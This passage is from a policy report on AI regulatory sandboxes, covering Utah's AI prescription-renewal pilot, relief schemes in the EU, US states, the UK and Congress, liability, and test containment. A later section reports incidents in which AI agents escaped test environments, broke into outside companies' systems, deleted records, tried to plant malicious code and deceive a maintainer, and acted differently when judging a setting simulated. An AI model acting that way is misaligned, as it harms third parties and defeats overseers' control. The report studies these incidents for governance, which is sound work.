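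The officials had a good answer about patients' safety in April 2026 but a weaker one about the later phases, which worried most critics because renewals would go out before any doctor saw them. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected in May that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". The officials' reply also did not explain why they had consulted individual clinicians but not the board. The two sides have since formed a joint working group.

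Outside testers had meanwhile tried to make the system misbehave (red-teaming). The office disclosed that they had found potential weaknesses when someone uses it with hostile intent. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that fixed limits prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. This conclusion is more reassuring about honest patients than about people who try to deceive the system.

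### Health records and riskier drugs

Critics also wanted the system to have access to patients' medical records. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has collected, but it doesn't reliably show a recent kidney test, a new diagnosis or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The doctor who wrote the original prescription may not hear of the renewal. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that Doctronic leaves it to patients to inform their doctors, although it sends its refill data to Surescripts.

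The office considered three options in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May:

- Option A would require each patient either to have retrievable health records or to accept a free remote appointment with a Doctronic clinician.
- Option B would have Doctronic recommend the same two things, let patients decline, and record their reasons.
- Option C would leave the pilot unchanged.

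The office chose option B. It argued that a strict requirement would limit access for people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. It also noted that Utah pharmacists can already issue an emergency refill from dispensing records alone, and that busy clinics often approve renewals without looking closely at recent tests.

The argument about access is weaker than it looks, because under option A a patient without records would need only one free appointment. The office conceded that the comparison with pharmacists was imperfect. Pharmacists talk to patients face to face and may know them, and a full record helps most with long-term illness.

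The memorandum also argued that records matter less because the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin and statins, and the memorandum said test results help doctors make decisions about both. It also proposed a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and up-to-date laboratory values for those on certain blood thinners.

The office made those proposals after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised the drug list. It wanted to remove flecainide, which controls heart rhythm. The system would have to ask about bleeding before each refill of three drugs that prevent clots, and send any worrying answer to a doctor. It would no longer renew short courses of steroids by itself. Doctronic's agreement now excludes flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate found in headache medicines.

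Clinicians hired or consulted by the state had reviewed the list before launch and recommended cuts. The boards' members still found risks that led to further changes, which supports the medical board's view that officials should have asked it first.

The office also found a legal problem in Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped a claim at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the first clause and exempting renewals from the cap. It is still unclear who would pay for a mistake. Michelle Mello, a health law professor who sits on the state's advisory group, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not decided whether the company bears the responsibility a prescribing doctor normally would. Doctronic says it has a malpractice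 policy that covers its AI.

### The federal regulator

The pilot may conflict with federal law, which Utah cannot waive. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* summarises two concerns from an article in the New England Journal of Medicine. The system may count as a medical device that needs Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review before use, and AI prescribing may breach federal misbranding law, which requires a licensed practitioner to prescribe.

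Utah says its agreements change only state rules and do not interfere with the FDA. It also says a licensed doctor's name appears on every renewal, though in the later phases that doctor may not have seen the case beforehand. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic can therefore operate for now, but it has no exemption, and the agency could change its mind.

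### From renewals to first prescriptions

In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026) considers the pilot's safeguards meaningful and most of the drugs low risk. She is more concerned about scope creep, in which approval of one limited use soon leads to much wider ones.

Utah has expanded the programme quickly, first adding Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines. In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots that could eventually run without a human reviewing each decision beforehand (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans for women. Neither had started by 8 October.

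The third company, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its system issues first prescriptions. Adults with acne submit facial images and answer structured questions, and the system chooses from a set of approved creams and gels. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne, and it must refuse or refer patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), doctors will approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review those for the next 500 after the system issues them, and then review samples. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

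The state's rules for such pilots are stricter than those Doctronic signed in 2025. Two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, the system must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a condition that should have blocked a prescription. A company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every prescription. Outside organisations will check the decision logs, so the state will no longer have to rely on a company's own doctors.

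These rules answer several of the criticisms of the Doctronic pilot, but they require a lot of supervision, and the office told the medical board that it had about 40 new proposals to evaluate. Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision by the office. By that month, the office had authorised an AI system to start treatments as well as renew them.

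## Which legal rules a sandbox relaxes

Doctronic needed relief from a single licensing rule. Some sandboxes relax no rules. A bill before the US Congress would create a sandbox that could relax almost any federal regulation.

### Four degrees of relief

The invented rule from the CV example shows the range. It requires employers to send every rejected applicant an explanation signed by a recruiter.

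If a sandbox offers only advice, the authority explains what the rule requires, such as whether an electronic signature counts, and the firm complies like everyone else. Norway's data protection sandbox works this way.

The rule also stays in force when the authority promises not to fine a firm. If the authority wrongly advises that an electronic signature is enough, it won't fine the firm for relying on that advice, but it can still order the firm to stop, and applicants can still sue if the law lets them.

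An authority can go further and promise not to enforce a named rule. If that rule requires signed explanations, the firm can then openly send unsigned ones. These are still unlawful, so applicants keep any right to sue over them, and the firm has to trust the authority to keep its promise.

A waiver relaxes a rule the most, because the rule stops applying to the firm during the test. If the rule requires signed explanations, the firm can then lawfully give applicants unsigned ones, and applicants can't complain about the missing signature unless the waiver preserves that right.

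One scheme can combine several of these. The FCA's fintech sandbox has offered individual guidance, letters promising no enforcement action, and waivers of the FCA's own rules. Legislators also use the terms loosely, and some "waivers" are promises not to enforce.

### The EU: protection from fines

Participants in the EU's AI sandboxes are not fined for breaching the AI Act if they keep to the sandbox plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith, according to paragraph 12 of *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, ai-act-law.eu's unofficial copy of the amended law. The protection extends to another law only if the authority responsible for that law was actively involved in supervising the test and gave guidance on how to comply. The CV firm would therefore want the data protection authority involved from the start.

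The supervising authority keeps its other powers. If a test reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the firm must reduce the risk. If that is impossible, the authority can permanently suspend the test.

Protection from AI Act fines is worth least to the small firms that the EU most wants to attract. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the Act caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and small and medium-sized firms get the lower cap. If the CV firm has a turnover of €2 million, it can be fined at most €60,000, while a company with a turnover of €1 billion can be fined up to €30 million. A small firm may worry more about data protection fines, which can reach €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is greater, although any fine has to be proportionate.

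The Act makes one real exception to existing law. Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data that someone lawfully collected for another purpose, if they are developing AI for certain public interests such as health or transport. Recruitment is not on the list. The reuse also must not lead to decisions that affect the people the data describes, so the exception does not cover a live trial on them.

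The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote several paragraphs of Article 57 but left the relief in paragraph 12 unchanged. It also made testing easier outside sandboxes. Makers of AI for products such as medical devices can now run real-world tests without joining a sandbox, and member states may allow similar tests for products such as cars. A firm that only wants to try its system on real people therefore has less reason to apply for a sandbox, though joining one still offers guidance, protection from fines, and an exit report that other authorities must take "positively into account" when they assess the product.

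Small firms may gain little from their priority in any sandbox that the AI Office opens, because few of them make systems that qualify. The regulation limits that sandbox to systems built by the company that also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

### Utah and Texas: relief from state rules

Utah promises not to enforce specific rules, as it did with the licensing rule for Doctronic. Under the 2024 law, the state's AI office can also negotiate milder terms, such as lower fines or time to correct a violation before a penalty. As first enacted, the law set a 12-month term for these agreements and allowed one 12-month extension.

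The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 goes further, at least in its wording. It lets participants test AI systems without a licence or other authorisation that state law normally requires. The Department of Information Resources runs the scheme, and each agency whose rules are involved must also approve the test. For up to 36 months, or longer if the department finds good cause, neither the attorney general nor a state agency may punish a participant for breaking a waived rule.

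Texas does not allow waivers of the Act's own prohibitions, which include bans on AI systems designed to encourage self-harm and systems developed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully.

### Britain's proposed AI Growth Lab

In October 2025 the UK government proposed an AI Growth Lab, which would let firms test AI products under temporary changes to regulations that hinder them. The government took evidence on the proposal until January 2026. Either the government or a lead regulator would run the lab, and a successful test could lead to a permanent change in the rules. Ministers would need new powers from Parliament to do this.

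The proposal would bar the lab from relaxing some protections, including those covering consumers, safety, fundamental rights, workers' rights and intellectual property. These categories are so broad that the lab's powers would depend heavily on how the government defines them. For example, a rule that only doctors may prescribe is a safety provision on almost any reading, but the lab would need to change that kind of rule to let an AI system prescribe.

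### The SANDBOX Act

The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let companies apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for relief from federal rules. AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text.

The office would have 14 days to pass an application to each agency whose rules are involved. The agency would then weigh the benefits against the risks and decide within 90 days, with one possible extension of 30 days. If the agency missed the deadline, the office would presume it had no objection. A company whose application was refused could appeal to the office's director, who could overrule the agency.

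Relief would last two years, with up to four renewals of two years each. The director would have to grant a renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and not fixed the breach. A company could therefore operate for ten years under relief that an agency had reviewed once.

The bill's terms mostly describe a promise not to prosecute or penalise, although it uses the word "waiver". *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, describes the bill as a government-wide programme of enforcement discretion.

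The bill tracker Policy Soup's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) still listed it in committee in June 2026. Cruz chairs that committee.

| Scheme | Relief | Who decides | Length | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | No fines for firms that follow guidance | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Depends on the project, can be extended | In force, sandboxes due by August 2027 |
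| Utah | Non-enforcement of named state rules | AI policy office and the agency concerned | 12 months, with one extension | In use |
| Texas | Waiver of state licences and other rules | Department of Information Resources and each agency concerned | 36 months, longer for good cause | In force since January 2026 |
| UK AI Growth Lab | Temporary changes to regulations | Government or a lead regulator | Time-limited | Proposed in October 2025 |
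| SANDBOX Act | Waiver or modification of federal rules | Agency concerned, with appeal to the White House | 2 years, with up to four renewals | Bill, in committee in June 2026 |

### The argument for relief

Some rules block a product because the people who wrote them never imagined it. If the law reserves a task for a licensed human, for example, an AI product that performs the task remains illegal no matter how much advice an authority gives the company.

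*Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) gives examples from comments that companies and think tanks sent to the White House. Transport rules often assume that a vehicle has a human operator, which could hold back driverless cars, ships and drones. Banks follow 2011 guidance on managing the risks of quantitative models, and a business group wants the Federal Reserve to clarify that the guidance doesn't apply to generative AI.

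Temporary relief from these rules lets legislators learn from experience with the product before deciding whether to rewrite them. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that waivers would help Congress distinguish regulations that serve an essential purpose from those that are merely obstacles.

Oddly, Cruz makes little use of this argument. According to Kraus, he relies more on competition with China and on the claim that light regulation made the early internet prosper. Those are arguments for fewer rules in general, and they apply equally to rules that suit AI well.

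### The deregulation objection

Allen's objection applies to every scheme that goes beyond advice. The public immediately gives up an existing protection in return for products that may be worth little. Allen finds that the few independent studies of fintech sandboxes measured what participants gained, such as investment and patents. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, who wrote one of those studies, warned that their results did not show sandboxes to be good for society overall. Allen thinks it "foolhardy" to rush into AI sandboxes that roll back legal protections.

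Her objection is strongest when nothing replaces the suspended rule. Doctronic's patients kept most of the licensing rule's protection while doctors approved every renewal, but they lose more of it in later phases. So how much protection a sandbox removes depends on both the rule it suspends and the conditions attached to the suspension.

Critics of the SANDBOX Act doubt that its main purpose is testing. Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner call the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank.

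The text of the bill gives them considerable support. It covers nearly every federal regulation, including those that Congress expressly ordered agencies to write. It defines an AI product as one that uses AI "in whole or in part", and also covers business models and production methods that use AI. A power company that used AI to run its boilers could ask for relief from an emissions limit if it could explain why its use of AI required this. The Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises corporate influence on government, found no apparent limit on how many rules an application could cover or how many applications a company could file.

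The bill also lacks some features of a test. It allows relief for use "on a limited basis" but doesn't cap the number of customers. An agency must consider whether the plan would benefit consumers, but also whether it would make the applicant's business more efficient, create jobs or advance AI. The section on the programme's purpose lists development, economic opportunity, jobs and innovation, but not safety.

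The White House would have a great deal of power. Kraus notes that the White House office could apply for a waiver itself, appeal if the agency refused, and then decide its own appeal. Other companies could then apply to use the same waiver. In *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform warns that exemptions for individual businesses could become political favours.

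If an agency stayed silent for 90 days, the office could proceed, but every waiver would still require a written agreement with the office and the agency head. Public Citizen therefore overstated the case when it wrote that waivers would be automatic after 90 days of silence. The bill doesn't explain what happens if the agency head refuses to sign, although most agency heads answer to the same president as the office does. The office would also have to publish its criteria for judging risk and report each year to Congress on who received waivers and from which rules, which is more transparency than Goodwin's criticism suggests. Still, the public would usually learn of a waiver after the decision, too late to object.

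IAPP's *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership* quotes Cruz's reply that companies would work in "a defined space bounded by guardrails for safety and accountability". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* also says the bill preserves accountability. A company would have to describe the foreseeable risks and how it would reduce them, report harmful incidents within 72 hours, and warn customers that the product was still in testing. The bill cannot waive statutes, state laws or a consumer's existing right to sue for actual damages.

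Those limits make the bill less drastic than its critics' headlines suggest, but a right to sue helps only where the law already provides one. Only agencies enforce many federal rules, which are often meant to prevent harm before anyone has a reason to sue. Federal food and drug law, for example, gives patients no right to sue over a breach. If the agency promised not to enforce such a rule, injured patients would have to rely on state law.

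Companies see the scheme's reach as an advantage. In *WTAS*, the Senate Commerce Committee's collection of endorsements, the chip designer Arm welcomed the clarity and predictability of a federal waiver process.

The bill would also provide a way to make temporary relief permanent. Each year the office would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them. Congress could then act by simple majority, without a filibuster in the Senate. Sponsors can fairly say that elected legislators would make the final decision. However, the list would also have to include any rule that the director thought Congress should repeal "for any reason", and the text doesn't make clear whether the fast procedure would apply to those rules.

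Most of this objection would not apply to a sandbox that admitted only products blocked by an outdated rule. The SANDBOX Act has no such restriction. Another bill, proposed by Senator Mike Lee in March 2026, would offer temporary federal waivers for products and services in general, not just AI, according to the summary in congress.wiki's *PIONEER Act* (2026).

### A rule that presumes a human professional

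The argument for relaxing a rule is strongest when the rule assumes that a person does the work. For example, requiring a brake pedal protects passengers when a human drives, but in a car with no driver's seat, the requirement only prevents testing.

A rule that fits AI systems poorly may still serve several purposes. Utah's licensing law ensures that the person renewing a prescription has medical training, and it gives the state someone to discipline after a mistake. The words "licensed practitioner" don't describe an AI system well, but patients still need competence and accountability. Kraus writes that self-driving cars arguably need new standards rather than none. He regrets that the SANDBOX Act does not favour adapting a rule over removing it.

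An older American scheme shows how to set conditions for relaxing a rule. Congress allowed the vehicle safety regulator to exempt up to 2,500 of a manufacturer's vehicles a year from a safety standard. One ground for an exemption was that the vehicles were at least as safe overall as those that met the standard. This condition protects passengers much better than a general weighing of risks against jobs and efficiency, because the manufacturer has to make up for any safety lost by not meeting the standard.

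The sandboxes differ in whether they can relax this kind of rule. Utah and Texas can suspend a state licensing requirement. An EU sandbox under the AI Act cannot, so a firm whose AI prescribed medicine in a country that allows only doctors to prescribe would still break the law. The SANDBOX Act could relax federal transport rules, but not the medical licensing rules that Doctronic originally faced, because those are state law.

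### A rule that bans discrimination

The argument fails for a ban on discrimination, because the ban does not assume that a human makes the decision. An applicant rejected through discrimination is wronged just as much by a program as by a recruiter. If the CV tool can reach the market only after the authority suspends the ban, the problem is with the tool.

None of the schemes openly offers to suspend a ban on discrimination. EU participants remain bound by equality law. The UK proposal lists fundamental rights among the protections it would not relax. Texas does not allow its ban on discriminatory AI to be waived, but that ban covers only intentional discrimination. A CV tool can easily disadvantage women without anyone intending it. Federal employment law, which also covers some unintentional discrimination, still applies in Texas.

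The SANDBOX Act couldn't waive that federal law either, because the law is a statute, but the Act could waive regulations that implement it. One of them requires employers to keep job applications for a year. If a company were exempted from that rule, discrimination would still be illegal, but an applicant would find it much harder to prove.

An agency reviewing the request would also get little help from the bill's definitions. The bill directs it to consider risks to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. Economic damage means "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, which excludes a lost job. Discrimination is not listed, although an agency might treat it as an unfair practice. The bill also protects the right of a "consumer" to sue but does not define the word, and the consumer of a CV tool is arguably the employer who buys it.

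The harder cases are rules that help people detect discrimination but also obstruct some AI products. American lenders must tell applicants why they were refused credit. The US Chamber of Commerce wants to relax this requirement because some AI models are too complex to explain fully. Congress wrote the basic duty into a statute, so the SANDBOX Act could change only the detailed regulations. If a state or country suspended the duty for a test, it could require the lender to report its decisions to the authority, broken down by race and sex. That might reveal discrimination against a group, but it wouldn't help someone who was refused because the lender had the wrong income on file.

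Checking whether the CV tool treats ethnic groups equally may require processing data on ethnicity, which EU law restricts. The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems do this in exceptional cases. The 2026 regulation extended the permission, with the same safeguards, to organisations that use such systems and to developers and users of other AI. The two employers testing the CV tool, like every employer outside the sandbox, can therefore check it for bias without a waiver. When legislators already know what is wrong with a rule, changing it for everyone avoids favouring the firms in a sandbox.

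### Who pays when a test causes harm

The EU keeps sandbox participants fully liable for damage to third parties. The Regulatory Review reports the concern that this may deter developers from joining. So few sandboxes are open that there is little evidence on whether it does.

A sandbox doesn't make a firm liable for anything new. If the firm released its tool on the open market, it would owe the same damages, probably to more people. But it would owe nothing if it waited or tested the tool only on stored CVs. If a court ordered the firm to disclose the monthly figures on rejections by sex and age, they might also help a claimant.

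Suppose a sandbox test is worth €50,000 to the CV firm, and there is a 5% chance that the tool wrongs applicants and costs them €2 million, so the expected harm is €100,000. For €20,000, the firm could pay recruiters to recheck a sample of rejected CVs, which would cut the chance of harm to 1% and the expected harm to €20,000. In the table, a liable firm is assumed to compensate applicants in full unless it runs out of money.

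| Situation | Firm's expected gain | Applicants' expected uncompensated loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liable, no rechecking | −€50,000 | €0 |
| Liable, with rechecking | €10,000 | €0 |
| Not liable, no rechecking | €50,000 | €100,000 |
| Not liable, with rechecking | €30,000 | €20,000 |
| Liable but has only €200,000, no rechecking | €40,000 | €90,000 |
| Liable but has only €200,000, with rechecking | €28,000 | €18,000 |

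A firm that can pay joins the sandbox and rechecks the CVs, because that is the only way it gains from the test. If rechecking were impossible or cost €35,000, liability would keep the firm out. Removing liability would bring it in, but the firm would then have no financial reason to recheck. The expected harm would return to €100,000, and the applicants, who didn't choose the tool and earn nothing from it, would bear all of it.

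The two bottom rows describe many start-ups better. A firm with €200,000 can't lose more than that, however much harm it does, so it too skips the rechecking. Participants remain liable under the EU's rule, so applicants then have a right to compensation, but the firm can't pay it.

Compulsory insurance would deal with this. If the insurer charged exactly the expected cost of claims, cover would cost €100,000 without rechecking and €20,000 with it. The firm would recheck the CVs, gain €10,000 and still be able to compensate applicants. But insurers charge more than the expected cost, especially for products with no claims history, and a premium of €30,000 would use up the whole gain. The authority could then pay part of the premium, because the public also learns from the test. Taxpayers would bear some of the cost of the experiment, and applicants would keep their claim to compensation.

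## Keeping harm inside the test

Insurance compensates people after a test has gone wrong, but the case for sandboxes assumes that little will go wrong during the test. Authorities and firms try to ensure this by limiting the test's size and length, having a human approve decisions, keeping decisions reversible, agreeing when to stop, and cutting the system off from the outside world.

### Caps, human approval and reversible decisions

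A cap limits how many people a faulty product can harm. If the two employers testing the CV tool receive 250 applications a week between them, a six-month test reaches about 6,500 applicants, but a firm that counts only its customers would report two. The cap also doesn't protect the people in the test, since an applicant the tool wrongly rejects loses as much as she would after a full release.

Caps also limit what the authority sees. Suppose a fault in the tool reveals an applicant's medical history to the employer once in every 20,000 applications. The fault has about a 28% chance of occurring at least once among 6,500 applicants, so the test will probably end without anyone noticing it. A release that reaches two million applicants would expose about 100 of them.

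Human approval stops individual mistakes before they take effect, as when doctors check Doctronic's first renewals in Utah. But it covers only the decisions a human reviews. In the CV test, a recruiter reads every CV near the bottom of the ranking, so a good applicant whom the tool places just below the shortlist gets no second reading. Reviewers also tend to relax when a system is usually right, and may catch fewer mistakes as the test goes on.

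Some mistakes can be corrected later. An employer can still interview a wrongly rejected applicant while the job is open, so the firm could hold all rejections for two weeks and have a recruiter check a sample. Once somebody else has the job, the employer can offer only an apology or money. The delay slows hiring, though, and speed was one of the reasons for buying the tool.

### Hard stops

A hard stop ends the test when a particular thing happens. In the CV firm's plan, the trigger is a gap between the rejection rates of different groups. The amount of harm done before the stop depends on how long people take to notice the problem and act. Because the firm reports once a month, the tool could rank more than 1,000 applicants unfairly before the authority sees the figures.

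Weekly reports would cut that to 250, but they would also cause false alarms. Suppose the limit is a gap of ten percentage points, half the applicants are women, and the tool rejects 80% of both sexes. Chance would produce a gap that large in about 5% of weeks, so a fair tool would have about a 70% chance of triggering the stop at least once over 26 weeks. With monthly reports, that chance would be negligible. A firm that wants a quick stop therefore has to accept false alarms, set a higher limit, or test on more people.

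### The price of isolation

Isolation can prevent nearly all outside effects, as long as it holds. It also removes the conditions that make a test informative. The CV firm could choose any of these settings:

| Setting | What could happen to an applicant | What the firm doesn't learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented CVs on an isolated server | Nothing | Whether the tool copes with real CVs |
| Old CVs on an isolated server | A leak of personal data | How the tool handles current applicants |
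| Current CVs, with the rankings hidden from recruiters | A leak of personal data | Whether recruiters defer to the rankings |
| Live use, with a recruiter checking every rejection | A wrong rejection that the recruiter misses | What recruiters do when nobody makes them check |
| Live use without checks | Any wrong rejection | What happens when most employers use the tool |

The firm learns more at each step down the table, and applicants carry more of the risk. Within one setting, a safeguard can reduce both the risk and what the firm learns. Removing names from the old CVs would make a leak less damaging, but the firm could no longer find out whether the tool ranks people lower for having a foreign name.

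Many test environments are only partly isolated. Waseem, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox*, describe one they built with Finnish companies. It connects to outside AI services and public databases, but only through a controlled gateway. It runs AI models separately from the software that controls access, and it keeps each organisation's work apart. Administrators have to approve people who apply for sensitive roles. The environment also records what users do, which helps people reconstruct what went wrong but doesn't prevent it.

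### A pedestrian's death in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was using to test its self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. Arizona let companies test these cars on public roads with few conditions, and it did not run a sandbox for them. But an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if needed, which is one of the safeguards that sandboxes rely on.

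The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The board concluded that the probable cause was that the operator was watching her phone instead of the road.

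The board also criticised Uber for assessing the risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly, and doing too little about "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Several months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The board listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight as further contributing factors.

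A cap on passengers or customers would not have protected Herzberg, who was neither and had not agreed to take part in the test. The same problem arises whenever a system acts in a public place. It is less serious for a CV-screening tool, though CVs name referees and former colleagues who never applied for the job.

The crash is also evidence for supervised testing. The board recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application before testing, including a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and have independent experts review it. A supervising authority with that power could have asked Uber why it thought one operator was enough.

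### Data and software that spread

Uber stopped its road tests after the crash, which removed the danger to other pedestrians. Ending a test does much less to limit the harm from a data leak. If someone copies 6,500 CVs from the firm's server, the copies may spread widely, and neither the firm nor the authority can retrieve them. The firm can warn the applicants, who can change a password but not their date of birth or employment history.

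Harmful software can spread similarly, by copying itself or getting into programs that other people install, so developers who test agents with hacking skills have to rely mainly on isolation.

### Agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got out of a test environment during a model evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, 2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also accessed other outside systems, including those of a customer of Modal Labs.

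The same month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth. In one incident, a model mistook a real company for the fictional target of the exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The fourth incident dated from January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, so for seven months nobody could warn the people affected.

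The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of incident because it had deliberately allowed internet access. Its *Incident Report* explains that AISI wanted to measure what models can do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainer.

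AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and stressed that no agent had escaped its sandbox. It had judged the risk of giving earlier models internet access acceptable, and conceded that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. An authority could make the same mistake by renewing a sandbox test on its old terms after the firm has upgraded its model.

Hard stops worked unevenly. AISI ended every run within an hour of its first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Axios reports that a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. A rule requiring them to stop after any such alert would have left them no choice, but it would also have interrupted many harmless tests.

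In the AISI case, the maintainer of the software project, who had no part in the test, refused the malicious code and so acted as a safeguard by chance. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, which had failed in Tempe.

OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and asked METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, to assess how the models had behaved. Anthropic agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, and AISI also planned a review by METR. Anthropic also strengthened its test environments and monitoring, and set conditions for partners who run its unreleased models without the usual safeguards. The company has since resumed outside cybersecurity testing, according to the news site PYMNTS.

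AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. It also wants evaluators to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and says containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. So the incidents are evidence about how reliably developers isolate models, not evidence that isolation is useless. But better isolation also makes tests less realistic. When Anthropic re-created one kind of incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model whose behaviour worried Anthropic most, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models were willing to do so about 30% of the time.

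This apparent progress is hard to interpret, because in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so they might behave better on the real internet, but they might not, since Mythos 5 had described the real internet as a simulation too. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world, and nobody can settle the question by repeating the test on real targets.

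### Does the AI Act cover these tests?

The companies told the European Commission about the incidents before the incidents became public. On 31 July 2026, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that officials were already discussing them with both companies and might "follow up more formally". The Commission has since asked more than 30 AI companies for information about safety, security and how they train their models. MLex, a regulatory news service, called this the Commission's first regulatory move under the AI Act. The Commission's panel of scientific experts held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to a Commission web page.

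The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. These investigations could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the answers.

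Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. It exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into use. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release, and the duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks apply only to models that meet that definition. On this reading, a developer testing an unreleased model has no duties under the Act, even if the model breaks into another company's systems.

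People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. There is some support for this view in the Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to consider risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The lawyers can answer that this duty applies only to models the Act covers.

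The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check compliance. That describes a planned trial much better than an accident in which an agent reaches a real company's systems during a test the developer meant to isolate. A test with deliberate internet access would fit the definition better.

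The lawyers seem to have the stronger argument for a model that never leaves the laboratory. Their argument is weaker once the developer releases the model, because the Commission can then ask whether the risk assessment took account of what happened in testing. The timing may also cause a dispute, because the incidents took place before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The exemption is only from the AI Act, so other laws, including those against unauthorised access to computers, still apply.

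If the lawyers are right, the Act requires closer supervision of the less dangerous test. The CV firm has to agree on a plan with an authority before its tool ranks any live applicants in a sandbox. A developer can test an agent with advanced hacking skills in an isolated environment without such a plan, and the Commission might have no power under the Act to penalise the developer if the isolation fails.

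The AI Kill Switch Act, an American bill that two members of Congress introduced on 23 July 2026, has a similar gap. They cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it, and to report serious incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach happened during a model evaluation, so OpenAI probably would not have had to report it.

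## Ethical concerns a sandbox addresses and those it creates

A test can stay within its limits and still wrong the people it involves. A CV-screening tool might rank older applicants last without leaking any files, and a hospital might train a model on records that its patients never agreed to share. Supporters expect sandboxes to catch such problems before release. Critics object that live tests cause some of the same problems for people who had little say in the testing.

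Data protection sandboxes in Britain and Norway have published reports on how they dealt with these concerns. Both offer advice but no legal relief.

### Discrimination

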